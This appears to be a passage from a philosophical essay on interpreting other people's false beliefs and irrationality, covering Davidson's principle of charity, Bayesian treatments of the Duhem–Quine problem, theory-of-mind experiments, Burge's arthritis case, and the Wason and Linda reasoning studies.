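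Ruth's case is a counterexample to the claim that nobody could be massively wrong. It is more plausible that nobody could be massively wrong without an explanation, and Ruth's history and the computer explain why she has false beliefs about oaks. If a man with good eyes and an ordinary upbringing walked about in daylight and was wrong about nearly everything he saw, although no drug, computer or liar had misled him, it would be hard to see what made it correct to attribute those false beliefs to him rather than other false ones. An interpretationist can conclude that no such man could exist. Someone who regards charity only as a way of finding out what people believe should conclude that no interpreter could discover him. Davidson claimed something close to this in 1974, when he wrote that we "could not be in a position to judge" that others had radically different beliefs. Neither conclusion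 refutes the sceptic, whose stories about demons, dreams and computers always include an explanation of the error.

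## Finding which belief is mistaken

An interpreter can know that someone has made a mistake without knowing which of his beliefs is false. The person himself may not know either. Suppose a woman is waiting at the roadside because she believes that the bus stops there and that one is due at ten. Ten o'clock passes and no bus comes. At least one of her beliefs is false, but she can't tell which just from the bus's failure to come.

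The French physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out in 1906 that experiments in physics have the same problem. A physicist who predicts a result relies on the theory she is testing, but also on assumptions about her instruments, her materials and anything else that might affect the outcome. If the prediction fails, she can deduce only that the theory or at least one of the assumptions is false. Quine extended the point to everything a person believes. He argued that beliefs face observation "as a corporate body" (quoted in Gershman, 2019), an idea known as the web of belief, and that a person can keep any belief if she is willing to change enough of the others. The woman could go on believing both that the bus stops here and that it was due by supposing that it came and she somehow failed to see it. On Quine's view, she could also question her understanding of "due" on the timetable, because he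 denied that there is a sharp line between being wrong about the world and being wrong about meanings.

### Sharing out the blame

Logic allows all these responses, but they are not equally reasonable. Suppose the woman has credence 0.9 that the bus stops here and 0.6 that one is due at ten, and treats the two questions as independent. The bus comes if and only if both beliefs are true. We get her credence in each of the four possibilities by multiplying. When no bus comes, she rules out that both beliefs are true, and divides the remaining credences by their total, 0.46, so that they add up to 1 again.

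| Bus stops here | Bus due at ten | Credence before ten | Credence after no bus comes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.54 | 0 |
| Yes | No | 0.36 | 0.78 |
| No | Yes | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| No | No | 0.04 | 0.09 |

Her credence that the bus stops here falls from 0.9 to 0.36/0.46, or 0.78. Her credence that one was due falls further, from 0.6 to 0.06/0.46, or 0.13, so the belief she held less firmly is more likely to be mistaken.

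Now suppose that she also has a clear view of the road. Under the third possibility, that the bus is due but doesn't stop here, she would see it drive past 98 times in 100. She sees no bus, which would happen only 2 times in 100 under that possibility, so its 0.06 falls to 0.0012. Repeating the division gives her a credence of 0.897 that the bus stops here, almost exactly what she started with, and only 0.003 that one was due.

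The philosopher of science Jon Dorling reached the same figures for a famous episode in astronomy. Pierre-Simon Laplace seemed to show that Newton's theory accounted for a gradual speeding-up in the moon's motion, and astronomers celebrated this as a triumph for Newton. John Couch Adams later found an error in Laplace's mathematics, so the observations conflicted with the theory after all. Astronomers were hardly troubled. Most of them had tacitly assumed that other influences, such as tidal friction, were too small to matter, and they gave up that assumption.

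Dorling (1982), in *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem*, argues that the astronomers responded as probability theory requires, although their response looks like dogmatism and many commentators had taken such episodes as evidence that scientists are irrational. He gives Newton's theory a credence of 0.9 and the assumption about other influences 0.6. He then estimates that only about 2 per cent of the credence astronomers gave to Newton's rivals went to theories that would predict an effect of the right kind. Abandoning Newton's theory would therefore have done little to explain the moon's motion, just as supposing that the stop has moved does little to explain why there is no bus on the road.

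Dorling also reverses the starting credences, giving the theory 0.6 and the assumption 0.9. The theory then falls only to 0.56, while the assumption falls to 0.067. He concludes that how much credence a belief loses depends more on how well its alternatives explain what happened than on how probable it was to begin with. He uses this to explain why a failed prediction damaged Marx's theory more than Newton's. Marx expected workers' living standards to fall, and plenty of plausible rival theories implied that they would rise.

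All these numbers are guesses about how nineteenth-century astronomers would have bet. Dorling replies that the verdict stays the same even if the numbers change a lot. Even if credence in the assumption starts at 0.99, it falls to 0.165, while credence in Newton's theory falls from 0.9 to 0.75.

In 2001 Michael Strevens proposed a simpler treatment. Evidence can show that two beliefs are not both true, and it can also bear on one of them in some other way. Strevens set the other effects aside, which gave him a formula that needs only the starting credences. For the bus it multiplies 0.9 by (1 − 0.6)/(1 − 0.54), which gives 0.78, as before. But when the woman can see the road, she also learns that no bus drove past, and the formula ignores this. Branden Fitelson and Andrew Waterman objected in 2005 that Strevens's idealisation is much stronger than it appears and oversimplifies the problem,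 and Strevens wrote a reply defending his approach. The disagreement matters for any general method of finding the mistaken belief, because it concerns how often we learn from an observation only that our beliefs can't all be true.

Deborah Mayo has a more basic objection to the approach. She nicknamed the moon calculation "Dorling's Homework Problem" (Hartmann 2024, *The Bayesian Research Programme in the Methodology of Science*). In *Duhem's Problem, the Bayesian Way, and Error Statistics*, she argues that such reconstructions don't help to show which hypothesis scientists ought to blame. A second passenger who was surer of the timetable than of the stop would draw the opposite conclusion from the same missing bus, and the calculation would support both conclusions. Mayo thinks that scientists solve these problems by testing the auxiliary hypotheses separately, so the woman should read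 the timetable. A Bayesian can agree and add that the timetable is more evidence, which will bring the two passengers closer together, although this would be due mostly to the timetable rather than to the original calculation.

Mayo's objection has less force against an interpreter, who wants to know which belief the woman will give up. For that, the interpreter needs the woman's own credences, however she formed them.

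The arithmetic also shows how long someone can reasonably keep making excuses. Suppose a Zande man has a credence of 0.99 that the poison oracle works and 0.8 that any particular dose is good. A working oracle with a good dose always answers correctly, and in all other cases the answer is right half the time. After one wrong answer, his credence that the oracle works should fall only to 0.95, while his credence that the dose was good should fall to 0.04, so he is right to blame the poison. But after three wrong answers in a row, his credence that the oracle works should be 0.44, because blaming the poison now requires three separate bad doses, while an oracle that doesn't work would account for all three errors.

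A belief can be the right one to blame by these standards and still be true. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, astronomers kept Newton's theory and supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus. They found that planet, Neptune, in 1846. Gershman cites Neptune to show that assumptions made to rescue a theory can lead to discoveries. Urbain Le Verrier, who had calculated where to look for Neptune, later explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit by supposing that there was another unknown planet, which he called Vulcan. Vulcan doesn't exist, and the mistaken belief was Newton's theory, though nobody had a good alternative until Einstein published one in 1915.

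### What a walk across campus can show

An interpreter faces the Duhem–Quine problem whenever she explains what someone does, because beliefs and desires produce actions together. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2011), in *Bayesian Theory of Mind*, give the example of Harold, a student who walks to the campus library on a Sunday and finds it locked. He probably wants a book and falsely believes that the library is open on Sundays. But he may be almost certain that it is closed and need the book so badly that he tries anyway. If he is carrying a book due back tomorrow, he may know that the library is closed and be going to the night drop box, in which case he has made no mistake.

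In *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (2017), Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues tested how people decide between such explanations. They showed people animations of a hungry student looking for lunch on a campus with two parking spots for food trucks. Three trucks (Korean, Lebanese and Mexican) sometimes visit, but at most two can park there on any day. In the main example, the student leaves his office and sees the Korean truck nearby. He walks past it and round a building until he sees the Lebanese truck in the far spot. Then he turns back and goes to the Korean truck.

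People who watched this judged that the student liked Mexican food best, then Korean, then Lebanese, and that he had set out believing the Mexican truck was in the far spot. They therefore inferred both a desire for something that never appears in the animation and a false belief about where it was. Walking past the Korean truck shows that he hoped for something better, and he turned back when he saw the Lebanese truck, so that wasn't what he hoped for. He would hardly have gone round the building unless he thought there was a fair chance of finding the Mexican truck there.

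The more he wanted it, the less confident he needed to be of getting it to make the detour, the same trade-off between belief and desire as with the woman and her umbrella. A longer detour is evidence that his belief, his desire or both were strong.

The researchers built a model of an ideal observer who reasons in this way. The observer considers many combinations of the student's beliefs, desires and perceptions, and gives each one a score by multiplying four probabilities:

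- how probable this situation, with these starting beliefs and desires, was beforehand;
- how probable it is that the student would see these things from where he stands;
- how probable it is that seeing them would turn his starting beliefs into these later ones;
- how probable it is that someone with the later beliefs and these desires would act as he did.

The probability of a combination, given what the student did, is its score divided by the total score of all combinations. The last factor is based on the assumption that he weighs the value of each meal against the effort of walking to it, and usually, but not always, takes the best available step.

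Sixteen people rated the student's desires and starting beliefs in each animation. Baker and colleagues compared the average ratings in 73 scenarios with the predictions of the full model and three simpler ones. The following table shows the correlations, where 1 means that predictions and ratings rose and fell together perfectly and 0 means that they had no such relation.

| Model | Correlation with desire ratings | Correlation with belief ratings |
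|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Student always knows where the trucks are | 0.72 | −0.02 |
| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| Direction of movement only | 0.62 | 0.77 |

A model in which the student's beliefs are always true predictably fails completely on beliefs, but it also does worse on desires. An observer who refuses to attribute a false belief has to assume the student walked round the building because they wanted Lebanese food, and then can't explain why they turned back. This is good evidence against a very simple form of charity, in which we interpret everyone as being right about everything.

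The model that uses only the direction of movement is a more serious rival. It does not represent what the student thinks or wants, and only links walking towards a place with ratings about what is there. Yet it predicted the belief ratings as well as the full model. Baker and colleagues reply that its predictions fell mostly into two clusters and missed the finer differences between scenarios, and that it did worst of all on desires.

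Their second experiment gives better grounds for preferring the full model. People watched animations of a man looking for lunch among three food carts, but this time they weren't shown which cart was where. They knew he liked Afghan food best, then Burmese, then Colombian, and that the Afghan and Burmese carts might be closed. In one animation, he could see the north cart from the start. He walked on until he could see the west cart, then went back to the north one without looking east. Nearly everyone worked out that the Afghan cart was in the west and closed, because if he had still hoped to find it, he would have gone on to the east. The north cart had to be Burmese, since he settled for it. Over 19 scenarios, the full model's correlation with people's judgements was 0.91, against 0.61 for the model based on movement.

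In that experiment, people used someone else's behaviour to learn things they didn't know about the world. When an agent seems to be mistaken, an interpreter should consider that she may be the one who is wrong. If a man with good eyes walks confidently to a corner she thinks is empty, there may be something there that she doesn't know about.

These correlations measure how closely the model agrees with people's judgements. The student was a shape on a screen and had no actual beliefs, so the experiments show how people interpret behaviour but not how often they interpret it correctly. The method also assumes that the agent plans well. In five further scenarios, the student took a long route when a shorter one would have been better whatever he believed or wanted. In 2011 Baker and colleagues found that these paths accounted for most of the model's largest errors, and the 2017 analysis left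 them out. An observer using this method could invent a belief to explain the path of someone who had simply taken a wrong turning.

The 2011 paper also suggests why people agree with the model less closely about beliefs than about desires. Someone who wants a drink reaches for the glass, but no movement shows so directly what she believes is in it. To someone watching, the man who poured petrol into his tonic would have looked just like a man who knew what he was drinking. The observer could quickly tell them apart by asking a question, although interpreting an agent's own words raises a further difficulty. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2024) extends the approach to the sentences people use to describe what someone else believes.

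### Wrong about the thing or wrong about the word

The friend on the quay had either misjudged the boat or used "yawl" in his own way. Some mistakes fall between these two kinds. Suppose the student has read the sign on the Lebanese truck, but points at it and says "That's the Mexican truck" because he thinks falafel is a Mexican dish. He could discover his mistake by looking up falafel in a cookbook, but not by looking more closely at the truck.

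Tyler Burge made a case of this kind famous in 1979, in *Individualism and the Mental*. A man has many ordinary beliefs about arthritis. He knows he has had it for years in his wrists and fingers, that it makes joints stiff, and that it is less serious than liver cancer. He tells his doctor he fears his arthritis has spread to his thigh. The doctor replies that this is impossible, since arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. The patient is surprised, but accepts the correction and asks what could be wrong with his thigh.

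Burge thinks the patient's response to the doctor shows that his fear was about arthritis. The patient admits that he was wrong about arthritis, instead of saying that he and the doctor have been using the word differently, and he could be wrong about arthritis only if he was thinking of it. Burge therefore rejects the interpretation that the patient uses "arthritis" for a wider range of complaints, including whatever is wrong with his thigh, which might make his fear correct.

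Burge then imagines the same man, with the same body, history and sensations, in a community where doctors and dictionaries apply "arthritis" to ailments of the thigh as well as the joints. There the man is not mistaken when he says his "arthritis" has spread to his thigh. Burge concludes that in this community the man has no beliefs about arthritis, since nobody there has taught him a word for it. A person's beliefs therefore depend partly on the people he learned his words from, and an interpreter who knew everything happening inside his body could still be unable to tell whether he was mistaken.

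Davidson was unconvinced. In *Knowing One's Own Mind* (1987), he grants that we often report what people think in their own words, but he calls this lazy, and suitable when any difference in meaning matters little. His example is a speaker who thinks that only inflammation caused by calcium counts as arthritis. If the speaker says that Carl has arthritis, and a friend simply repeats this to a doctor trying to diagnose Carl by telephone, the doctor may be misled. The friend should add that the speaker thinks arthritis must be caused by calcium.

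Davidson is right that the bare report leaves out something the doctor needs. But his fuller report still uses the word "arthritis" to say what the speaker is wrong about, as Burge would expect. There is also evidence, besides the word, that Burge's patient is mistaken about the disease. He thinks the disease in his hands has spread, so he will probably expect the tablets that help his hands to help his thigh too. A man who knew that the two complaints were different, and only thought "arthritis" was the name for both, would not expect this.

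### The earth, the electron and the missing planet

In *Thought and Talk* (1975), Davidson similarly considers a person's other beliefs when he questions whether the ancients who supposedly thought the earth was flat were thinking about the earth. He says that we identify the earth partly as one of several large, cool, solid bodies that circle a very large, hot star. If someone believes none of this, Davidson thinks we should be less confident that he is thinking about the earth, though he still might be.

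This doubt applies to more people than the flat-earthers. Bad Ancient's *Did people in ancient times believe the Earth was flat?* explains that the flat earth was one early theory, and that by the end of the fourth century BC a round earth was the most common view. But Aristotle, who did much to spread that view, thought that the earth stood still at the centre of the universe, and he had none of the beliefs about the solar system that Davidson lists. He argued that the earth is round partly because it casts a curved shadow on the moon during an eclipse. This earth casts that shadow, so it would be very odd to say that Aristotle had discovered the shape of something else.

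Sherlock Holmes raises the same problem for Davidson. In *A Study in Scarlet*, Watson is astonished to learn that Holmes has never heard that the earth goes round the sun, yet readers have no doubt that Holmes is wrong about the earth. Davidson could reply that Holmes, like Burge's patient, shares a language with people who know better, while Aristotle had no such astronomers to rely on. But this reply doesn't help with Aristotle's shadow, and it is less confusing to say that Aristotle and we have different beliefs about the same planet.

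Hilary Putnam explained how this is possible in a series of papers in the 1970s. He argued that what a word refers to depends on the things its users were dealing with when they introduced it and what those things are really like, not just on the description its users would give. When Archimedes called something gold, he was talking about the same metal as a modern chemist, although he knew nothing of atomic numbers. He would have been wrong to call a piece of some other metal gold, even if no test available to him could have revealed the mistake.

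Putnam applied this to scientific theories. Niels Bohr at first described electrons as particles that circle the nucleus on definite paths, like planets. Later physicists rejected this picture, but they thought they had learned something about the same particles Bohr was discussing. Putnam recommended giving an earlier scientist the benefit of the doubt. If a reasonable change to his description would make it fit something that really produces the effects he was trying to explain, we should interpret him as talking about that thing.

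This is a kind of charity, but it makes Bohr largely wrong about something real instead of right about something else. It also has a limit, as Le Verrier's two planets show. His description of Neptune wasn't perfect, but a real planet was pulling on Uranus, and his errors were about that planet. Nothing corresponds to Vulcan, however generously we adjust what he said. His false belief was that such a planet existed. The sun's gravity, as general relativity describes it, explains the motion of Mercury that he attributed to Vulcan.

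### Errors near the centre

Some false beliefs are still much easier to attribute than others. Suppose an American visitor to Britain hears one child say that penguins live at the North Pole and another say that penguins are covered in chocolate. She should conclude that the first child is wrong about penguins and suspect that the second is using the word for something else. (He is. Penguin is a brand of biscuit.)

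She could defend both conclusions with rough figures. Suppose one child in ten thinks penguins live at the North Pole, one in a million thinks the birds are covered in chocolate, and one in a thousand uses "penguin" to mean something else that would make the remark true. A mistake about where the birds live is then 100 times as likely as an unusual meaning, while a mistaken belief that they are covered in chocolate is 1,000 times less likely. Quine's warning that bad translation is more likely than extreme silliness follows from these figures, without any special rule about charity.

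Errors near the centre of the web are rare because central beliefs are connected with many others. A child who knows that penguins swim, hatch from eggs and have feathers has many chances to discover that they are not sweets, but he could be wrong for years about which pole they live at without running into difficulty. If he were also wrong about the swimming, eggs and feathers, the interpreter would doubt that he meant the birds, just as she would doubt that someone who said "yawls" have feathers meant boats.

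The rule that central errors are harder to attribute has exceptions. Burge described one in 1986, in *Intellectual Norms and Foundations of Mind*. A man who has grown up among sofas, and can pick them out as well as anyone, comes to suspect that they are not furniture for sitting on. He thinks they are works of art or religious objects, that most would collapse under a person's weight, and that everyone else has been misled. Few beliefs about sofas are more central than the belief that people sit on them. Yet his theory is plainly about sofas, because he points at the right objects, understands what other people say about them, and proposes tests that would show whether he is right. His explanations also make it much less likely that he has merely confused two words.

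An interpreter can also wrongly assume that what is central to her own beliefs is central to the agent's. The earth's path round the sun is basic to an astronomer's picture of the world, but it was of no importance to Sherlock Holmes, who could be ignorant of it without being confused about anything he cared about. Illness can also leave a person wrong about things that are central by anyone's standards, such as whether the woman he lives with is his wife. One-factor and two-factor theories of delusion disagree about what has gone wrong in such cases.

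When someone seems to have a false central belief, the interpreter can check whether the error has spread to his other beliefs and actions, as researchers do after editing a single fact in a language model. If Burge's man believes his theory about sofas, he should sit on hard chairs, warn his guests and wonder why furniture shops sell cushions. If he sits on his own sofa every evening without hesitation, he probably doesn't believe the theory, even though he means the same thing by "sofa" as everyone else.

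## How much irrationality an interpreter can attribute

Burge's man has a bizarre theory about sofas, but he reasons about it sensibly and can say how to test it. An interpreter may also meet someone who has all the information he needs and still seems to draw the wrong conclusion. Davidson allows for some irrationality of this kind. As Labinaz points out, he thinks that "great or obvious deviations from rationality" threaten the intelligibility of the beliefs we attribute, but he is vague about how great is too great. The philosopher Daniel Dennett is stricter. He holds that treating something as a believer means assuming it is rational, so we cannot coherently describe someone whose beliefs plainly contradict one another. Yet psychologists have found simple problems that most intelligent people get wrong.

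### Four cards and a bank teller

The psychologist Peter Wason devised the selection task in the 1960s. Stich (1985), in *Could Man Be an Irrational Animal?*, describes a version with four cards, each half hidden by a mask:

- Card A has a circle on the left, and the mask covers the right.
- Card B has no circle on the left, and the mask covers the right.
- Card C has a circle on the right, and the mask covers the left.
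- Card D has no circle on the right, and the mask covers the left.

Four cards each have one half masked. The rule is that if a card has a circle on the left, it has one on the right too. People have to name the cards they must unmask to find out whether all four obey the rule. The answer is A and D, because only a card with a circle on the left and none on the right would break the rule. Card C can't break it, whatever is under the mask. In one group of 128 university students, five got this right. The most common wrong answers were A and C together, and A alone.

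An interpreter can't make either popular answer correct by supposing that these students took "if" to mean "if and only if". On that reading, a circle on either side without one on the other would break the rule, so the students would need to see all four cards. Some of the students who had chosen only A then took the masks off A and D and found a circle under each. They agreed that D broke the rule, but still insisted that they had only needed to look at A.

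People do far better with some familiar materials. When the rule was that a sealed envelope must carry a fivepenny stamp, 22 out of 24 people chose the right envelopes. Richard Griggs and James Cox later gave students in Florida, who had no such postal rule to remember, a similar problem and found no improvement. So the 22 may have been remembering how the post worked, and their success doesn't show that they had a general grasp of "if".

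The other famous problem, about probability, comes from Tversky and Kahneman's *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). They described Linda to 142 students in British Columbia. She is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. As a student she studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. The students then judged whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement, and 85 per cent chose the second answer. But every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the second answer can't be more probable than the first.

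Tversky and Kahneman call this mistake the conjunction fallacy. They think people answer by judging how closely Linda resembles each type of person, and she resembles a feminist bank teller more than a bank teller. When they had some students rank a longer list of statements about Linda by resemblance and others rank it by probability, the two groups' average rankings had a correlation of 0.98.

They also looked for more charitable explanations. The students may have taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist, which would make their answer reasonable. People are less likely to read it that way if they rate each statement separately, and even less likely if the first statement says that Linda is a bank teller "whether or not" she is active in the feminist movement. The table gives the percentage who favoured the feminist bank teller in each version.

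| Task | People | Favoured the feminist bank teller (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the more probable statement | 142 | 85 |
| Rate each statement from 1 to 9 | 119 | 82 |
| Rate each statement, with "whether or not" added | 75 | 57 |
| Choose which statement to bet on, to win $10 | 60 | 56 |
| Rate each statement, after several statistics courses | 64 | 36 |

Doctors made the same mistake about patients. They tended to judge that a woman with a blood clot in the lung was more likely to have both shortness of breath and partial paralysis than to have partial paralysis. Over five such problems, they ranked the pair of symptoms above the less likely symptom 91 per cent of the time. The researchers asked 62 doctors whether they had assumed that a listed symptom was the patient's only one, and 60 said they had not.

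### What people mean by "probable"

The students may have understood "bank teller" but misunderstood "probable". Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999), in *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited*, point out that in everyday speech "probable" often means "plausible". They explain that students would hear the question this way because people generally expect what a speaker tells them to be relevant, a principle central to the philosopher Paul Grice's account of conversation. Anyone who thinks the question is about mathematical probability can answer it without reading the description of Linda, so a cooperative listener looks for a meaning that makes the description relevant.

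Hertwig and Gigerenzer first gave the problem to 18 students in Munich, and 15 of them ranked the feminist bank teller above the bank teller. Each student then had to explain the question to an imaginary person who didn't know the German word for "probability". Only 7 of their 39 explanations were mathematical, and the most common was "possibility". Twelve of the 15 students who broke the conjunction rule gave no mathematical explanation.

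In a second experiment, some students in Salzburg first had to say how typical Linda was of each group. This gave them a use for the description and a reason to think that the probability question, which came next, was about something else. Of these students, 59 per cent broke the rule, against 88 per cent of those who answered only the probability question. Among students who thought aloud as they worked, the figures were 27 and 82 per cent.

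A third group of 20 students read about 200 women who fitted Linda's description and estimated how many were bank tellers and how many were feminist bank tellers. None of the students gave a higher number for feminist bank tellers. Hertwig and Gigerenzer acknowledge that the wording is only part of the reason, since people also do better when they estimate numbers than when they rank statements. Both sides agree that asking about frequencies makes the mistake less common, but they still disagreed about whether it removes the mistake when Hertwig and Kahneman ran joint experiments with Barbara Mellers as arbiter. *Do frequency representations eliminate conjunction effects* (2001) reports those experiments.

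Like the listener on the quay, an interpreter here must choose between attributing a mistake and attributing an unusual meaning. The bet is the best way to decide, because someone who uses "probable" to mean "plausible" would still pick the option more likely to win them ten dollars. Fewer people made the mistake when they bet, which suggests that some of the original 85 per cent had only misunderstood the question (though Tversky and Kahneman suspect that betting makes people think harder). But more than half of those who bet still chose the feminist bank teller.

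Tversky and Kahneman also devised a bet that doesn't mention probability or describe anyone. Students chose a sequence of colors and could win $25 if it turned up somewhere in 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. One option was red, green, red, red, red. Another was the same sequence with an extra green at the start. The shorter sequence is the better bet, because it turns up whenever the longer one does. Most of the 260 students chose the longer one, presumably because the extra green makes it look more like what this die would produce. It is hard to explain their choice by saying they misunderstood a word.

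### Whether an experiment could show that people are irrational

In *Can Human Irrationality Be Experimentally Demonstrated?* (1981, reprinted in 2008), the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen argued that no result of this kind could show that people are irrational. He found it odd that psychologists thought so poorly of students' reasoning when the same students go on to run the sophisticated institutions of modern civilisation.

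Cohen's main argument starts from the claim that we have only our intuitions to tell us what good reasoning is, meaning our immediate and untutored judgements that one thing follows from another or is more probable than another. On his view, a theory of how people ought to reason is the simplest set of principles that fits most of these judgements. A psychologist who wants to describe people's underlying ability to reason has to start from the same judgements and simplify them in the same way, so she will arrive at the same principles. If people's underlying ability had been different, their intuitions would have been different too, and so would the theory of how they ought to reason.

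Cohen accepts that people make mistakes, which he compares to slips of the tongue. Linguists distinguish a speaker's competence, which is his knowledge of his language, from his performance, which is what he says on a given occasion. A tired man who muddles his verbs still knows English. Similarly, Cohen thinks that the students' competence in reasoning was faultless, and that something about the task interfered with their performance.

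Stich accepts the comparison with language but uses it to argue against Cohen. Korean and French speakers have different linguistic competences, and Stich sees no reason to assume that everyone has the same competence in reasoning. If competences differ, Cohen's method yields several theories of how people ought to reason, and he has to say which is right. If he says that each is right for the person who has that competence, then even a very stupid inference is acceptable from anyone disposed to make it. If he chooses the majority's theory, he has to accept that it is right to ignore regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme results to be followed by more ordinary ones, since most people seem to ignore it. Stich thinks this just shows that most people infer badly. In his view, we judge an inference by the considered standards of experts in that kind of reasoning, just as we rely on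 experts' standards in physics.

Cohen's view gets some support from how another group of doctors reacted when the researchers confronted them with their answers. The doctors didn't defend the answers, and most seemed surprised and dismayed. People react this way when they have slipped, which suggests that the doctors already accepted the rule they had broken. The students' responses fit this pattern less well. The researchers gave 58 of them two arguments. One was that Linda is more likely to be a bank teller than a feminist bank teller, because some bank tellers aren't feminists. The other was that she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller, because she resembles one. Sixty-five per cent found the second more convincing.

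Even where Cohen is right about competence, an interpreter needs to know about performance. Knowing that a doctor would accept the right rule in a seminar barely helps her predict what he will say about the next patient.

### Fifteen principles of charity

"Charity" can mean anything from a warning against arrogance to a ban on ever finding fault. Thagard and Nisbett (1983), in *Rationality and Charity*, distinguish five levels, from the weakest to the most severe:

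1. Don't assume in advance that people are irrational.
2. Don't give any special advantage in advance to the view that they are irrational.
3. Don't call people irrational without an account, based on evidence, of what they are doing when they break the rules.
4. Call people irrational only if the evidence is overwhelming.
5. Never call people irrational.

Each of the five levels applies to three activities, which makes fifteen principles. In translation, the interpreter avoids attributing contradictory or absurd beliefs; in inference, violations of the rules of deductive or inductive reasoning; and in choice, violations of the standards of good decision making. Thagard and Nisbett accept the three principles at level 3, find the six at levels 1 and 2 too weak to be much help, and reject the six at levels 4 and 5.

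Their case against strong charity in translation includes Hegel's claim that a thing moves because it is both here and not here at the same moment. Hegel uses the ordinary German words for "and" and "not", and he means to challenge the principle that contradictions can't be true. A translator who made the sentence consistent would hide his view from readers. They also cite Gellner's account of the *agurram*, a kind of holy man among the Berbers of central Morocco. People believe that God selects him, but the surrounding tribesmen select him themselves by using his services, and this matters to how the society works. Gellner thinks the concept is incoherent and survives because it is useful.

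On inference, they rely on experiments like those of Tversky and Kahneman. People say, for example, that a hospital with 15 births a day is no more likely than one with 45 to have an unusual proportion of boys on a given day. If boys and girls are equally likely, more than 60 per cent of the babies will be boys on about 15 days in 100 at the smaller hospital and 7 in 100 at the larger one. Untrained people don't know the statistical rule, and psychologists can describe how such people reason instead, so at level 3 we can call the answer irrational by the best standards available.

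Thagard and Nisbett are more cautious about calling choices irrational. Many beliefs and desires lie behind any action, and one that nobody has noticed may justify it. For example, a man who makes bad bets may enjoy gambling. But they want independent evidence that he does, because otherwise an interpreter could justify any choice by inventing a pleasure.

Thagard and Nisbett give several reasons for stopping at level 3. An interpreter who is never allowed to find fault can't discover how people reason, and nobody can teach people to reason better without admitting that they reason badly. Mistakes may also show that the accepted rules need revising. Thagard and Nisbett suspect that strong charity appeals to people who believe in equality, and reply that equal rights have never depended on equal skill at logic. They add that assuming everyone reasons perfectly can be unkind, because it implies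 that people who disagree with us or harm us must be selfish or wicked.

Level 3 seems about right, but it treats success and failure differently. It lets an interpreter call a correct answer rational without knowing how the person reached it, but requires a detailed account before she calls a wrong one irrational. The students in Plymouth who accepted valid arguments because they already believed the conclusions would get undeserved credit for reasoning well.

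A translator begins with no account of how her speakers reason, so Henderson (1987), in *The principle of charity and the problem of irrationality*, limits charity to the first draft of a translation. The translator then uses the draft to explain what people believe and do, and corrects it as her explanations improve. Charity no longer constrains her at this stage, and she should attribute beliefs and practices that she can explain. Henderson argues that charity is a special case of this rule, because at first she has no way to explain a mistake. For instance, Hegel's translator learns "und" and "nicht" from thousands of sentences that contain no contradiction. She can then translate a contradiction in Hegel if she can explain why he would have wanted to assert it.

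### Some inferences but not all

It would be absurd to require anyone to be perfectly rational. Any belief has infinitely many logical consequences, and even checking beliefs for consistency soon becomes impossible as their number grows. Suppose someone has 100 beliefs, each of which could be true or false regardless of the others, and checks a complicated claim about them by going through every combination of true and false. There are 2<sup>100</sup> combinations, or about 1.3 × 10<sup>30</sup>. At a billion a second, this would take 40 trillion years, nearly 3,000 times the age of the universe. There are often quicker methods, but nobody knows one that is quick in every case.

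The philosopher Christopher Cherniak proposed a weaker requirement in *Minimal Rationality* (1981). An agent with a given set of beliefs and desires must make some, but not necessarily all, of the sound inferences that are apparently appropriate given that set. It must also sometimes remove inconsistencies among its beliefs and perform some of the actions that make sense given those beliefs. An agent that never did any of this would have no beliefs, because nothing would distinguish its believing one thing from its believing another.

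This explains what is wrong with both extremes. The students who failed the selection task made plenty of inferences, such as that they needed to see card A, so we can easily regard them as believers who made a mistake. A parrot that says "It's raining" and infers nothing from it doesn't qualify as a believer. But Cherniak's condition requires only "some" inferences and doesn't say how many are enough, and an interpreter will also want to know which ones an agent makes. If the mother at the seaside said she believed that every museum was closed and then set off for the maritime museum to look at the ships, we would wonder whether she really believed it, even if she also drew several subtle conclusions from it about museums in Peru.

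Cherniak connects such lapses with memory. He describes a man who knows that a flame can ignite petrol, knows that he is holding a lit match, and does not want to die, but uses the match to see whether a petrol tank is empty. The man's knowledge about petrol is in his memory, but he fails to recall it when it matters.

### Believing a contradiction

Some inconsistency is reasonable. An author may believe each of the 300 claims in her book and also believe, because people make mistakes, that at least one of them is false. If she has a credence of 0.99 in each claim and treats them as independent, her credence that all 300 are true should be 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 0.05. Her beliefs can't all be true, but it would be foolish to give any of them up without knowing which one is false.

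Other cases are harder to defend. In *Logic for Equivocators* (1982), Lewis admits he used to think that Nassau Street in Princeton, where he lived, ran roughly east to west, that the nearby railroad ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. By the ordinary rules of logic, he could have inferred anything from these beliefs, including that the moon is made of cheese, which he did not believe. The railroad runs north to south, so either it runs north to south or the moon is made of cheese. But it is parallel to Nassau Street, which runs east to west, so it doesn't run north to south, and therefore the moon is made of cheese.

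Lewis explained this by fragmentation, the division of an agent's beliefs into separate bodies, each consistent and each active in different situations. One fragment contained his belief about the street, another his belief about the railroad, and both contained the belief that the street and the railroad were parallel. No fragment contained all three beliefs, so he never believed their conjunction. Once he put the fragments together, he changed his mind and concluded that both ran roughly from northeast to southwest.

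Thagard and Nisbett similarly suggest that people organise their beliefs into sub-systems, so that a contradiction in one need not spread to the rest. Fragmentation also helps explain people who are consistent but can't retrieve something they know. Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo point out that someone may be unable to think of an English word ending in "mt", although she knows how to spell "dreamt". The information is available to her when she is spelling the word but not when she is searching for a word with that ending.

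Davidson divides the mind for a different reason. In *Deception and Division* (1986), he imagines Carlos, who has failed his driving test twice and has a discouraging instructor. Carlos knows that his evidence as a whole points to another failure. He finds the thought painful, so he dwells on his charm and his acquaintance with the examiner until he believes he will pass. His wish to avoid the thought of failing has caused this belief, but it is no reason to think the belief true.

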